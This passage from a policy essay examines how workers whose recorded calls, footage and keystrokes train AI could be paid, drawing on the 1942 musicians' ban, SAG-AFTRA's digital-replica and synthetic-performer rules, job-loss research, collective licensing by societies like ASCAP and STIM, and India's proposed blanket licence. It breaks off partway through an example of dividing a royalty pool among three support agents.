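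### Which conditions hold in 2026

Few workers whose skills are recorded could stop production. Only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and a strike loses much of its force once the recordings exist. The record companies' stockpile lost value because the public wanted new songs, but a support model trained on last year's calls can handle most of this year's and keep learning from the calls it takes. Workers will keep some leverage because new products and new faults will still require some fresh examples from people, but they have the most leverage before the recording starts.

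Replacement recordings are also easier to find now than during the 1942 ban. The British musicians' union blocked exports of records to the United States then, and only a few came in from Mexico and Cuba. Today a company that wants video of people folding towels can buy it from homes in Chennai, and no union controls that supply.

Some jobs have a unit that can be counted. The container royalty charges for cargo that union members did not pack, and the equivalent in a support centre is a call that no person answered, which the company already counts. Meta's recordings of employees' mouse clicks are a harder case. A general-purpose AI that learned to use menus from those employees might book travel for one customer and check invoices for another, and no single unit covers both. The developer could count the text the AI produces, but that does not show whose work the AI replaced.

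The companies that train the most capable models are about as few as the large record companies were in 1942, while the employers who record their staff number in the thousands, as the coal operators did. Collecting payment from the developers would be simpler, but a support agent has a contract with her employer and cannot strike against a company she doesn't work for. Petrillo's members could in effect strike against the record companies, because those companies also hired them to play.

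Of the conditions for paying workers, knowing whom to pay is the easiest for companies to meet, but they may be about to destroy the records it depends on. A call centre's files show who handled each call, even if most of those agents have since left. Stripping names from the files protects the workers' privacy but also removes the only list of people to pay. Google agreed to strip identifying details from Spirit Airlines' emails before using them, so unless someone keeps a separate record of who wrote what, nobody will know who should receive any later royalty on that archive.

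## How much would be owed if payment followed the human labour replaced?

A company that has removed the names from its records may not know whom to pay, but it can still estimate what human labour would have cost if it had not used the recording or the AI. A *counterfactual-labour baseline* is a payment based on that estimate. Its three main forms are the cost of paying people to produce the training data again, the wage of the person the company would have hired instead of using the AI, and the earnings a worker loses after the AI replaces them.

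### The cost of writing it all again

The *replacement cost of data* is what it would cost to pay people to produce an equivalent dataset from scratch. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated it for the text behind 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that a person writes 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Thirty words a minute is 1,800 an hour, so

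cost per word = $3.85 ÷ 1,800 ≈ $0.0021

At that rate a 70,000-word novel costs $150 and a trillion words cost about $2.1 billion.

Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures so that generous assumptions could not explain the result. Thirty words a minute is slow typing, but it leaves no time to think. They say their own paper would have taken about two hours at that speed and, in a footnote, that it took considerably longer. Their method puts the cost of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing, or about 80 cents a word. At that price, a trillion words would cost $800 billion.

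Even the low estimate is far above what developers spent on training, including hardware, energy and sometimes engineers' salaries. Kandpal and Raffel put the cost of the data at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which is above that range. They also compared the estimated cost of the data with the annual revenue of ten organisations that had trained large models. It exceeded a tenth of annual revenue for eight of them and the full year's revenue for three.

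These numbers measure effort and are a poor guide to what the data are worth. Kandpal and Raffel define replacement cost as the price of an equally useful dataset, but most developers disclose only how much text they used, so the calculation is based on word count, without adjusting for quality. A page of spam costs as much as a page of a medical textbook. If a developer learned to train an equally good model on half the text, its bill would halve. Datasets were doubling in size every eight months when the paper came out, so the bill would have almost tripled each year regardless of how much the models improved.

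Replacement cost therefore works better as a ceiling on the price than as the price itself. No buyer would pay more for existing text than the cost of commissioning new text of the same quality, and nobody would commission most of the web at any price. Replacement cost does have one advantage over the market, which is that every worker would get the same hourly rate, even one whose records closely resemble her coworkers'. In Cullen and colleagues' bargaining model, she can get nothing for them.

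Employers have already paid recorded employees for their effort. Recreating a year of calls by 100 support agents on $40,000 each would cost $4 million in wages, the same amount the company paid them to take the calls. By this measure, the agents would be owed more only if recording counts as a second job, as De Stefano argues.

At the market rate paid for home videos in Chennai, replacing Build AI's 100,000 hours of factory footage would cost a little over $200,000. A tailor who wore a camera for ten eight-hour days would be owed about $160. This rate pays for recording time, so the tailor would be owed the same amount whether the footage taught a robot to sew shirts or was never used.

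Kandpal and Raffel accept that a large bill before training would leave AI development to the richest companies, and they suggest a share of revenue instead. They also point out that most web pages carry no machine-readable record of the author, so a developer could calculate the full amount owed and still not know whom to pay.

### Paying the actor who would have been there

Hollywood has the most detailed rules for basing payment for AI on the human work it replaces. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won these rules in 2023 after a 118-day strike. They cover *digital replicas*, computer-generated copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. According to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), a studio that makes a replica of an actor and uses it in the same film must pay her normal daily rate for the days she would have needed to perform the scenes herself. The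 studio estimates the number of days in good faith, using objective criteria.

An actor who earns $2,000 a day gets $6,000 if her replica plays scenes that would have taken her three days. She also gets residuals if the replica stays in the film and the same performance in person would have earned them. The studio owes nothing extra if her contract already covered those days, she also performed in the scene in person, or she has the kind of flat-fee deal that highly paid actors sign. To use the replica in a different film, the studio needs her consent and must pay at least the union's minimum day rate.

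This works for film because a production already has a script, a shooting schedule and a contract with a daily rate, and studios know from long experience how many days a scene takes. The main weakness is that the company that owes the money makes the estimate.

The 2025 contract for commercials sets a higher price. According to SAG-AFTRA's summary (2025), performers are owed at least 1.5 session fees for each commercial in which their replica performs, plus the usual fees for airing it. A session fee is the standard payment for one recording session, so session pay is at least 50% higher for a replica than for the person. There are exceptions, such as when the performer's existing pay already covers the work.

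The contracts also deal with the stockpile problem that weakened the musicians' strike in 1942. Any consent to make new performances with a replica lapses while actors are on strike against the advertisers. A similar rule has applied to film and television studios since 2026.

### A role with no actor behind it

A *synthetic performer* is an AI-generated character that looks like a real person but is not recognisable as anyone in particular, so there is no individual whose daily rate applies or who can refuse consent. In 2023 the studios agreed only to notify the union when they used a synthetic performer in place of an actor, and to bargain over payment, "if any".

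In the 2026 talks the union wanted more, and its proposal became known as the "Tilly tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. Swezey (2026), in *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*, describes it as a fee that would make synthetic performers cost as much as real ones. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, producers would have paid the money into a compensation fund. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter because the studios were not yet using synthetic performers and dislike writing rules for a technology before anyone has used it.

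In the contract summarized in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers state that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They have to show that value over both a live actor and a digital replica of a real one. They must also notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. If they break these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed what a human would have earned. Members ratified the contract on June 4 with 91 percent of the vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). It runs until mid-2030.

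The wording on damages matters because a cap at the human's pay would make breaking the rule a good gamble. Suppose a role pays $10,000, a synthetic performer costs $1,000, and the union wins half of its cases. With damages of $10,000, the producer's expected cost is

$1,000 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $6,000

which is well below the cost of hiring the actor. Damages would have to reach $18,000 before the synthetic performer stopped being the cheaper choice. An arbitrator can now award that much but doesn't have to, and the contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that this uncertainty is itself a deterrent. He also expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which may worry a producer with a studio booked more than the damages do.

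The test and the tax would probably allow synthetic performers in much the same roles. If a synthetic performer costs as much as an actor, a producer will choose it only when it can do something the actor can't. But the tax would raise money from those roles, while under the test the union would have to bargain for money each time.

Advertisers had already accepted something close to the Tilly tax in 2025. Their contract bars producers from using a synthetic performer primarily or materially to save money. A producer who does so must pay the union's benefit plans the equivalent of everything a human would have earned in the role. For an allowed use, if at least one human also appears on camera, the producer owes the plans 1.5 session fees, plus the applicable contributions and fees for airing the commercial. If the commercial has no human performers, the two sides negotiate the amount. Paying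 the plans avoids having to identify who lost the role, which nobody could do. But the actor who would have got it may receive nothing, especially if she works too little to qualify for the benefits.

### Old performances as training data

Actors have won much less for the use of their past work as training data. The 2023 contract required the union and the studios to meet regularly about "remuneration, if any" for such use. Under the 2026 contract, a studio must notify the union if it sells an unrelated company a licence to train a commercial, public-facing AI system on its performances. If the union asks, the studio must also meet to discuss the licence, and the discussion can again include "remuneration, if any". The rule doesn't cover a studio that trains its own system.

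The writers' 2026 deal also provides for notice but does not require payment, according to RedShark News. Voice actors in television animation got the improved live-action AI terms in their own contract, according to *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026), published before the vote. They ratified the contract in October (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

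The commercials contract is stricter. Producers cannot use performances made under it to train generative AI, or let anyone else do so, without the union's consent. But under the full agreement between SAG-AFTRA (2025) and the advertisers, a producer that transfers the rights to a commercial is no longer responsible for complying with that section.

A union may have good reason to prioritise charges for replaced roles over payments for data. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that trains AI on creators' work and then sells AI-generated content in competition with them. Without payment for her data, a creator has to sell enough of her own work to afford to stay on the platform. With a share of the AI revenue, she can afford to stay even if the AI takes her sales. She may be better off, but the platform no longer needs to leave her any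 sales. A charge on each role that AI takes has the opposite effect, because it makes replacing people more expensive.

### What a displaced worker loses

The wage for a role is a poor guide to what a worker loses with the job, because earnings can stay lower for decades. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, followed American workers through Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. Men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost an average of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. These totals cover the 20 years after the layoff, with later losses discounted by 5 percent a year. A worker who had earned $50,000 a year would lose $70,000 in the first case and $140,000 in the second.

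The figures in NBER's *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss* cover men under 50 who had been in their jobs for at least three years. They had more to lose than most call-centre staff, few of whom stay that long.

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used the skills listed in online job advertisements to measure how fast each occupation was changing. They attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in the worker's old occupation require new skills, and workers who lack them move to lower-paid occupations.

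A Goldman Sachs study reached a similar conclusion from surveys that follow people over many years. KTVZ, an Oregon television station, reports that workers displaced from occupations disrupted by technology could take a month longer to find a new job. Their real earnings fell by more than 3 percent, while other displaced workers lost almost nothing, and a gap of 10 percentage points remained ten years after the job loss. Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over the decade as other technology-displaced workers, according to Fortune (2026). Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites research that found that among people who lost jobs in the Great Recession, those aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work afterwards than those aged 35 to 44.

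A payment that matched each person's loss would give a 60-year-old in a small town far more than a 28-year-old graduate in a city who did the same job. That is fair as compensation, but it would give employers a reason to lay off the 28-year-old first. A flat payment, or one based on years of service, would avoid this but would overpay or underpay almost everyone.

Some union contracts already include severance pay tied to technology. In 2023, the Las Vegas hotel workers' union won $2,000 for each year of service for members who lose their jobs to technology. A worker with ten years of service would get $20,000, less than a third of the $70,000 that a long-serving worker earning $50,000 a year would lose on average from losing their job when the economy is strong.

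Such clauses also depend on the reason for the layoff, and the employer, who knows that reason best, can describe it as a reorganisation. An employer can also avoid layoffs by not replacing people who leave. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, a company of 100 shrinks to about 41 in four years without owing severance. The people it would have hired in those years lose out, but nobody can identify them.

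### One hundred claims handlers

Suppose an insurance company employs 100 claims handlers at $50,000 each and buys an AI system that does the work of 60 of them. It saves $3 million a year in wages and spends $600,000 a year on the AI, including supervision and errors. If payment followed the labour replaced, the company would owe the 60 people who lost their jobs a percentage of the wages saved.

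| Charge on wages saved | Company pays per year | Company's yearly gain if it automates | Each displaced worker gets per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2.4 million | $0 |
| 25 percent | $0.75 million | $1.65 million | $12,500 |
| 50 percent | $1.5 million | $0.9 million | $25,000 |
| 100 percent | Nothing, because it doesn't automate | −$0.6 million | Nobody loses a job |

With the full charge, the company would save $3 million by replacing its handlers, pay out the same amount and still have to buy the AI, so it would keep its handlers. That would be a success if the aim were to protect jobs, and Crabtree-Ireland defended the Tilly tax as a way to make economic incentives "drive work for humans". But the scheme would collect nothing to compensate workers.

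If the company paid workers half the wages it saved, each would get $25,000 a year. Ignoring interest, that would cover an average loss of $70,000 in just under three years, or $140,000 in between five and six. The company would pay $1.5 million out of a gain of $2.4 million. That is more than half the gain because the payment is based on wages saved, without subtracting the cost of the AI.

More generally, the company automates only if

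(1 − charge rate) × wages saved > cost of the AI

If the AI costs $0.6 million, the company still gains from automating at any rate below 80 percent. If it cost $1.8 million, the limit would be 40 percent, and the 50 percent charge would stop the project. A single rate for every company will therefore block some automation and take only a small part of the gain from the rest.

### When the work triples

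In the first year, anyone can check the number of workers replaced, because the payroll has dropped from 100 to 40. Suppose the company handled 100,000 claims a year before the change, or 1,000 per handler. The AI now handles 60,000 of them. Three years later, the company handles 300,000 claims a year. The 40 remaining handlers still handle 40,000, and the AI handles 260,000.

The company says the AI replaced 60 people, the number it laid off. The union says 260, because that many handlers would have been needed to do the AI's work at the old staff's pace. A consultant points out that handlers with modern software could each manage 2,000 claims a year, so 130 would be enough. A charge of half the replaced workers' wages would come to $1.5 million a year by the company's count, $6.5 million by the union's and $3.25 million by the consultant's.

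Nobody can tell from the accounts whether the extra claims replaced human labour, because the old payroll describes a company a third of the size. The extra claims may come from cheap insurance for cracked phone screens, which pays out $40 at a time. A human handler costs $50 per claim, so without AI the company would never have sold those policies, and the extra claims replaced no one. Or the customers may have come from a rival that has since laid off its own handlers, in which case the lost jobs are real but were at another company.

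The wage also becomes uncertain. If AI pushes handlers' pay down to $40,000, a charge based on current wages falls by a fifth, and the company benefits from a drop in pay that its own system helped cause.

The actors' rule could have the same problem. Producers can estimate how many days a performer would have worked because they still film most scenes with people. Once replicas are routine, writers may add scenes that no studio would have paid to film, and an estimate of the days saved will mean little.

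### Time limits and falling baselines

One remedy is to set the baseline before the AI is introduced and end the payments after a fixed period. The company records its staff, wages and workload in the year before the change, then pays half the wages of the 60 lost jobs for three years, regardless of later growth. The total is $4.5 million, or $75,000 per worker, which is slightly more than the average loss in good times and about half the average loss in bad times.

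Another option is to let the baseline fall each year. If it covers all 60 jobs in the first year and then 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of them, the company pays the same $4.5 million over five years. The decline accounts for some of the 60 workers leaving anyway, and gives the comparison less weight as it becomes less reliable. But after three years each worker has received $60,000 instead of $75,000. Displaced workers often cannot borrow against later income, so the shorter schedule probably suits them better.

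Each company's charge period should start when it introduces its AI. If the charge ended for everyone on the same date, companies would have a reason to delay introducing AI until then.

Time limits can also apply to the use of a recording rather than the payment for it. Under the commercials contract, an advertiser can normally use a commercial for 24 months and then has to negotiate again. It can keep a replica only until the last commercial made with it reaches that limit, unless the performer agrees to extensions of up to 24 months each. Otherwise it must delete the replica and certify the deletion within 90 days. When the limit is reached, the performer can bargain again, based on what the replica is worth by then.

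Claims handlers would have to demand, as a group, that the company delete or renew the whole system after two years. That would preserve their bargaining power, whereas a limit on payments would let the company keep the AI after its obligation ended.

Neither remedy helps with companies that never employed the workers. A new insurer that opens with an AI system and ten handlers has no earlier payroll, so it has replaced nobody and owes nothing. It can take customers from the older company, which is still paying for the 60 handlers it replaced. The older company may then have to lay off some of the remaining 40.

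## Could a collective licence cover recorded work?

If companies pay according to how many of their own jobs AI replaces, a new insurer that never employed claims handlers owes nothing, even though its AI was trained on records of handlers at work. If the handlers controlled those records together, they could charge everyone who trained AI on them, including companies that had never employed a handler. They could do this through a *collective licence*, a single permission that a body grants on behalf of many contributors at a common price. Songwriters have licensed their music this way for more than a century through *collecting societies*, which license many people's rights together and pass on the money.

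### Piano rolls, restaurants and radio

In the early 1900s, player pianos read songs from holes punched in rolls of paper, and the companies that made the rolls paid composers nothing. The US Supreme Court sided with the companies in 1908, reasoning that a roll was not a copy of the song because people could not read it as music. Workers whose skills are recorded are in a similar position today, because a machine can learn from recordings that the law mostly doesn't treat as theirs.

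Congress gave composers a right over piano rolls and records in the Copyright Act of 1909. But the largest roll maker, the Aeolian Company, had already signed exclusive deals with many music publishers, and lawmakers feared a monopoly, so they attached a *statutory licence*. Under such a licence, the law itself grants permission, contributors cannot refuse, and a public body or formula sets the price. Once a composer had let one company record a song, any other company could record it too for 2 cents a copy. The rate stayed at 2 cents until 1978, although prices had risen about sevenfold by then.

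Composers could also charge businesses that performed their songs for profit, but no composer could visit every dance hall to collect. In 1914 Victor Herbert and other composers, together with several publishers, founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP). Three years later Herbert won a Supreme Court case against a New York restaurant that charged its diners nothing extra for the music. ASCAP could then sell restaurants, and later radio stations, a *blanket licence*, which lets a customer play anything in the catalogue as often as it likes for one fee. A thousand composers dealing separately with a thousand venues would need a million contracts, but they need only two thousand if everyone deals through a society.

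Radio stations eventually found a substitute, as Cullen and colleagues' bargaining model would predict. They set up a rival society, BMI, in 1939. When ASCAP raised its price, most stations dropped its songs for about ten months in 1941 and played BMI's music and tunes that were out of copyright. ASCAP settled for much less than it had asked.

In the same year ASCAP settled an antitrust case with the Justice Department by accepting a *consent decree*, a settlement that a court enforces. Under the decree, as later amended, ASCAP must license anyone who asks, treat similar customers alike and leave its members free to sell licences directly. If ASCAP and a customer cannot agree on a price, a federal judge sets a reasonable one. In 2014 a judge set the internet radio company Pandora's rate at 1.85 percent of its revenue, after ASCAP had asked for as much as 3 percent.

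### What each step costs

A collecting society has to pool the rights, set a tariff, find out what its customers used and pass on the money. In the United States, SoundExchange does this for the digital recording royalties that support the session players' fund.

Pooling costs SoundExchange almost nothing, because a statutory licence covers every recording, including those whose owners never joined. Three judges, the Copyright Royalty Board, set the tariff for five years at a time after hearings for which both sides hire lawyers and economists. In 2021 they charged free internet stations 0.21 cents each time one listener heard one recording. The stations report what they played and to how many people. A station with 1,000 listeners that plays 15 songs an hour therefore owes

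1,000 × 15 × $0.0021 = $31.50 an hour

SoundExchange deducts its costs, roughly 5 percent, and the law fixes the split of the rest. Half goes to the owner of the recording, usually a label, 45 percent to the featured performers and 5 percent to session musicians and singers. The session musicians and singers together get about $1.50 for that hour.

A society without a statutory licence has to recruit its own members and customers. ASCAP, one such society, keeps about 10 percent of what it collects. Finding the right person to pay can be harder than collecting the money. When the United States opened a new society for songwriters' streaming royalties in 2021, streaming services gave it $424 million for songs whose owners they had failed to identify.

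### The first licences for AI training

In September 2025, Sweden's music society, STIM, signed what it calls the world's first collective licence for AI with Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs. According to CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, STIM began with two start-ups and a small catalogue to test the system. Licensees must use outside software to trace each AI song back to the human songs that influenced it. STIM charges for training and also when people listen to the results. The announcement gives no rates, but a STIM executive said in Euronews' *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company* that AI companies would pay a mix of fees and revenue shares, including an upfront payment for training.

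In *Two components*, the German collecting society GEMA asks music-generating services for 30 percent of their net income, such as subscription fees. A service that earns little still owes a minimum that depends on how much music it generates. People who later use the AI's songs, for example as background music, must also pay at least as much as they would for human songs. The licence applies to any service operating in Germany, wherever it trained its model.

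GEMA's price of 30 percent of income could hardly work for a general-purpose model. If societies for music, books, photographs and films each charged that much, they would together claim 120 percent of the model's income.

Web publishers are trying to automate licensing. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard for attaching licence terms to a web page in a form that software can read. A publisher can allow search engines to index a page but charge for AI training, either each time a program copies the page or each time an AI uses it in an answer, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL)*. The RSL Collective published the final version, *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification*, in December 2025. It also offers to negotiate licences and collect payments for its members, and a report quoted by Copyhype (2025) likens it to ASCAP.

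More than 1,500 organisations back the standard, but the supporters named in RSL Collective's *The RSL 1.0 Standard* are mainly publishers, web-infrastructure companies and standards bodies. None of those named is a frontier AI developer, and the document reports no payments.

Sellers with enough to offer don't need a collecting society. Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* describes the deals Universal Music made directly with the AI companies Udio and Stability AI in October 2025. In the market for workplace records, the employer is in Universal's position, with enough records to sell on its own.

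### India's licence that nobody can refuse

India has the most detailed government plan. *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), by a committee of its industry department (DPIIT), proposes a mandatory blanket licence. AI developers could train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully, and its owner could not refuse. Developers would pay a share of their gross global revenue from the AI to a single non-profit body, which would pass the money to a copyright society for each type of work. They would owe nothing until the AI earned money, and the royalties would also apply to models they had already trained.

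A government-appointed committee would set the rate and review it every three years, and either side could challenge it in court. The proposal names no rate, but it cites an Indian case in which radio stations had to pay 2 percent of their advertising revenue for recorded music. At 2 percent, a developer with $1 billion in revenue would owe $20 million.

The committee rejected ordinary collective licensing because a society might hold out for a price that only the largest developers could afford. It also noted that many fields have no society and some owners cannot be found. Its main argument for a compulsory licence is that an AI trained on whatever happens to be available will be biased. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for a free exception that owners could opt out of. By contrast, the digital-rights group SFLC.in says in *Comments on DPIIT Working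 Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* that the plan takes away creators' control over their work and has no safeguards for personality rights, which protect a person's identity.

The plan has stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026, but it had not appeared by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Meanwhile, an Indian court has removed some of the pressure on developers. In July the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using articles by the news agency ANI, according to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. The judge's preliminary view was that the training did not infringe copyright. He also said that having to get licences from many sources would make developing such models uneconomic.

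That affects the price of a licence, because buyers won't pay much for permission they don't need. GEMA has had more success. It sued OpenAI in 2024, and in November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs. The question is open in the United States. DPIIT quotes a federal judge who ruled for Meta in 2025 but expected authors with better evidence of lost sales to win many such cases.

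### What other governments favour

EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data analysis unless the owner has opted out, normally in a form that software can read. A 2025 study for the European Parliament recommended replacing this with a general permission to train, combined with a right to payment that creators could not sign away and that only collecting societies could exercise. Another study for the Parliament recommended a statutory licence, with the royalty set at the lowest rate that would keep creators producing. DPIIT summarises both studies.

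In December 2024 the British government also preferred an exception with an opt-out. Its consultation drew 11,500 responses and strong opposition from the creative industries, and the government had not announced a decision by November 2025. Australia ruled out a free exception in October 2025 and asked an advisory group to consider a paid collective licence. The US Copyright Office would rather let voluntary licensing develop, with *extended collective licensing* as a fallback. This lets a society that represents much of a field also license the work of people who haven't joined, unless they opt out. The office warned that rates fixed by law are hard to undo, and the 2-cent rate that lasted until 1978 supports that warning.

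### An opt-out and a levy

Pasquale and Sun (2024), in *Consent and Compensation*, propose giving copyright owners both a way to opt out and payment. An owner who finds that an AI has produced a copy of her work, or something very close to it, would send the developer a notice with the evidence. If the claim held up, the developer would have to act, for example by removing the work from its dataset, filtering the AI's output or trying to make the model unlearn the work. Developers could handle these objections once a year to limit the cost of retraining. An owner could not object to training alone, because she would have to document copying in the AI's output.

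Owners who stayed in would share a levy on AI companies. Pasquale and Sun consider basing it on the number of datasets, training runs or answers, or on a share of revenue. In their example, a 5 percent levy on a company with $10 billion in revenue would raise $500 million. They also answer the common objection that the money would be trivial once divided. A single payment of $5 million for Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that AI developers have used, would come to at least $25 a book, and $50 million would come to $250. Developers that had already licensed much of their data would owe less, and small non-profits might owe nothing.

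They suggest setting the levy by comparing data with a developer's other two main inputs, engineers and computers. A company that spent $1 billion on each of those would owe $1 billion for data. This is a weak way to value anything, because the answer depends on how finely someone divides the inputs. If electricity counted separately from computers, data would be one of four inputs instead of one of three.

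Their precedent is a 1992 American levy on digital audio recorders and blank media. It shows how much it matters what a levy covers. In 1999 a court ruled that a portable MP3 player was not a digital audio recorder under the law, so the levy did not apply to the devices people went on to buy.

The main problem for recorded employees is that the levy goes to copyright owners, who may be their employers. An insurer could collect a levy on reports its claims handlers wrote. Pasquale and Sun leave open whether an author or her employer should be able to opt out when the employer owns the copyright. An opt-out would not help a support agent much either, because an AI can learn to ask the same questions she does, in the same order, without copying a sentence she wrote.

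The *learnright* comes closer to what she needs. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) proposes an exclusive right to license the use of a work for AI training. An owner would not have to show that the AI had copied anything, because learning from the work would itself require a licence. But the right would still belong to copyright holders, and the market would set the price. Pasquale and colleagues think the market would probably produce a fair share because AI can learn from many sources. In Cullen and colleagues' model, having many sources pushes the price towards zero, so a learnright would do little for an agent who sold alone.

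### How a screen recording differs from a song

A collecting society can license a song because copyright law requires permission to use it, and it can pay the right person because the song has a registered owner and usually a standard code. A screen recording of someone filling in a claim form has no registered owner or standard code, and copyright probably doesn't protect the movements it shows. The employer also holds the only copy.

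The Indian proposal shows that a copyright licence would do little for such a worker. A company that lawfully had a tailor's head-camera footage could use it to train a robot. If the footage counts as a film, its owner would normally be the producer, meaning the business that arranged the recording. DPIIT also wants performers in films to get royalties. Indian law counts anyone who gives a performance as a performer, including jugglers and snake charmers, but it mostly excludes people who appear in a film incidentally and without a credit. A court would probably see a tailor at her machine that way.

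The usual ways of setting a royalty also fit recorded work badly. The study that recommended the lowest royalty sufficient to keep creators producing was about authors and artists. A support agent produces recordings just by doing her job, so her employer can get more of them without paying any royalty. A fair royalty for her would need another basis, such as the work she stands to lose.

A share of revenue can also leave her unpaid. A support company that trains an AI on its agents' calls and uses it only in-house has no AI revenue to share. The society would have to charge for use instead. If the system answered a million calls a year, a tariff of 5 cents a call would raise $50,000, or $500 for each of 100 recorded agents.

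Workplace records are in one respect easier to police than songs or web pages, because a company that wants a call centre's archive usually has to get it from the call centre. Anybody can copy a song or a web page, and Pasquale and Sun note that many AI companies have ignored websites' requests to keep out. A law could require employers to report each time they trained an AI on their records or sold them for that purpose. A sale like Spirit Airlines' would then be reported when it happened, while the proceeds could still be shared.

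### The right that workers would need

Parliament or Congress could give people recorded at work a learnright of their own. It would cover training an AI on the recording, and selling the recording for that purpose, no matter who owns the file. Employers could still replay calls to settle complaints or check quality. To include keystrokes and hand movements, the right would have to apply to any record of an identifiable person working, without requiring originality.

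To keep employers from taking this right through a standard clause in the employment contract, lawmakers could copy the European Parliament study's design for authors. Workers could not sign away the payment, and only a collecting society could claim it.

The society would need a way to find and pay workers after they left their jobs. Each recording could carry a number in place of the worker's name, and the society could keep the list that links numbers to people, so the AI developer would never see the names. The society would have to guard the list well, because hackers might try to steal it and employers might try to use it to find out who had complained.

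A union could win much of this by contract, without a new law. An employer could promise not to train on its workers' records or transfer them without a licence from the society, and to make any buyer accept the same terms. The promise about buyers matters because the actors' AI rules stop binding an advertiser once it transfers a commercial. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a bankrupt company can escape many of its promises, so a contract alone might not have kept Spirit's emails from Google.

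### Workers who would rather refuse

Some workers would turn down any royalty because they don't want the system built at all. Their position depends on the kind of licence.

| | Voluntary licence | Extended licence | Statutory licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose records it covers | Members' only | Everyone's in the field, except those who opt out | Everyone's |
| Can one worker refuse? | Yes, by not joining | Yes, by opting out | No |
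| Can the group refuse? | Yes, unless competition law prevents it | Yes, unless competition law prevents it | No |
| Who sets the price | The society and the buyer | The society and the buyer | A public body |
| What a worker who does nothing gets | No payment | The same as members | A payment, if the society can find her |

A voluntary licence gives each worker the most freedom, but a buyer can deal directly with workers who haven't joined the society. In a call centre where most agents leave within a year, there will always be many non-members.

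An extended licence covers workers without asking each one for permission. DPIIT cites four conditions that European broadcasters consider necessary. The society must represent a large part of the field and be open about its prices and costs. It must pay non-members on the same terms as members and let them leave, and it must search for people it cannot identify and hold their money for several years. The search requirement suits call centres. The requirement to represent a large part of the field is harder to meet, because few office or factory workers belong to any organisation that could claim to represent their occupation.

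A statutory licence pays more people, but workers lose the power to refuse as a group, which Cullen and colleagues' model suggests is worth far more than a royalty. In the example with three workers and an AI better than any of them, each worker earns 60 if they can refuse together and nothing if the firm owns the records. If a statutory licence instead let the firm use the records for a share of what the AI produces, the AI would fill all three positions and produce 360. A 2 percent royalty would give each worker 2.40, and a 5 percent royalty would give each 6.

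The rate could not go much above 17 percent, which would pay each worker 20. At a higher rate, the firm would keep less from each position the AI filled than the 100 a person produces, so it would start hiring people again. The royalty would raise nothing with the weaker AI, whatever the rate, because the firm uses that AI only as a threat to push wages down. Real workers' losses would be smaller because they can usually find another job, which the model rules out. But a royalty on use would still not compensate them for wage cuts made by threatening to use AI.

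The Indian committee would reply that a group with a veto could block useful technology. That worry is reasonable for the text of the whole web, where a few large owners could leave a gap in what every AI knows by refusing. It is less convincing for the calls of 100 agents, because the company could hire people to produce new examples if the agents asked for too much. Competition authorities may take the worry more seriously if one society covers a whole occupation and sells licences to every company in it. American antitrust law took away ASCAP's power to refuse a licence, and the same could happen to a society of support agents.

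One worker's refusal is unlikely to save her job under any of these licences, but she may still have good reasons to refuse. A company cannot easily copy her voice convincingly from other people's calls. A statutory licence could therefore let workers keep their voices and faces out of training while covering everything else, which would answer part of SFLC.in's objection. An agent who used that exception could still receive her share for the transcripts.

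## How would a royalty pool be divided?

A *royalty pool* is a sum, often a share of revenue, that contributors divide by a rule. For an individual worker, the rule can matter as much as the size of the pool. In the last section's example, a licence tariff of 5 cents a call raised $50,000, and an equal split gave each of 100 agents $500. An agent who took ten times as many calls as a colleague might object to that split, and so might the only agent who could handle a rare fault.

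### Three agents and $12,000

Suppose three support agents recorded the calls that trained an AI system, and they share a royalty pool of $12,000. Priya supplied 50 hours of calls about password problems, and Dan supplied 30 hours of nearly identical calls. Rosa supplied 20 hours of calls about billing disputes.

Whenever the system answers a call, it looks up a similar past call and logs which one it used. Out of every 100 lookups, 45 retrieve Priya's calls, 15 Dan's and 40 Rosa's. Dan's calls are as good as Priya's, but hers usually rank slightly higher in the search results.

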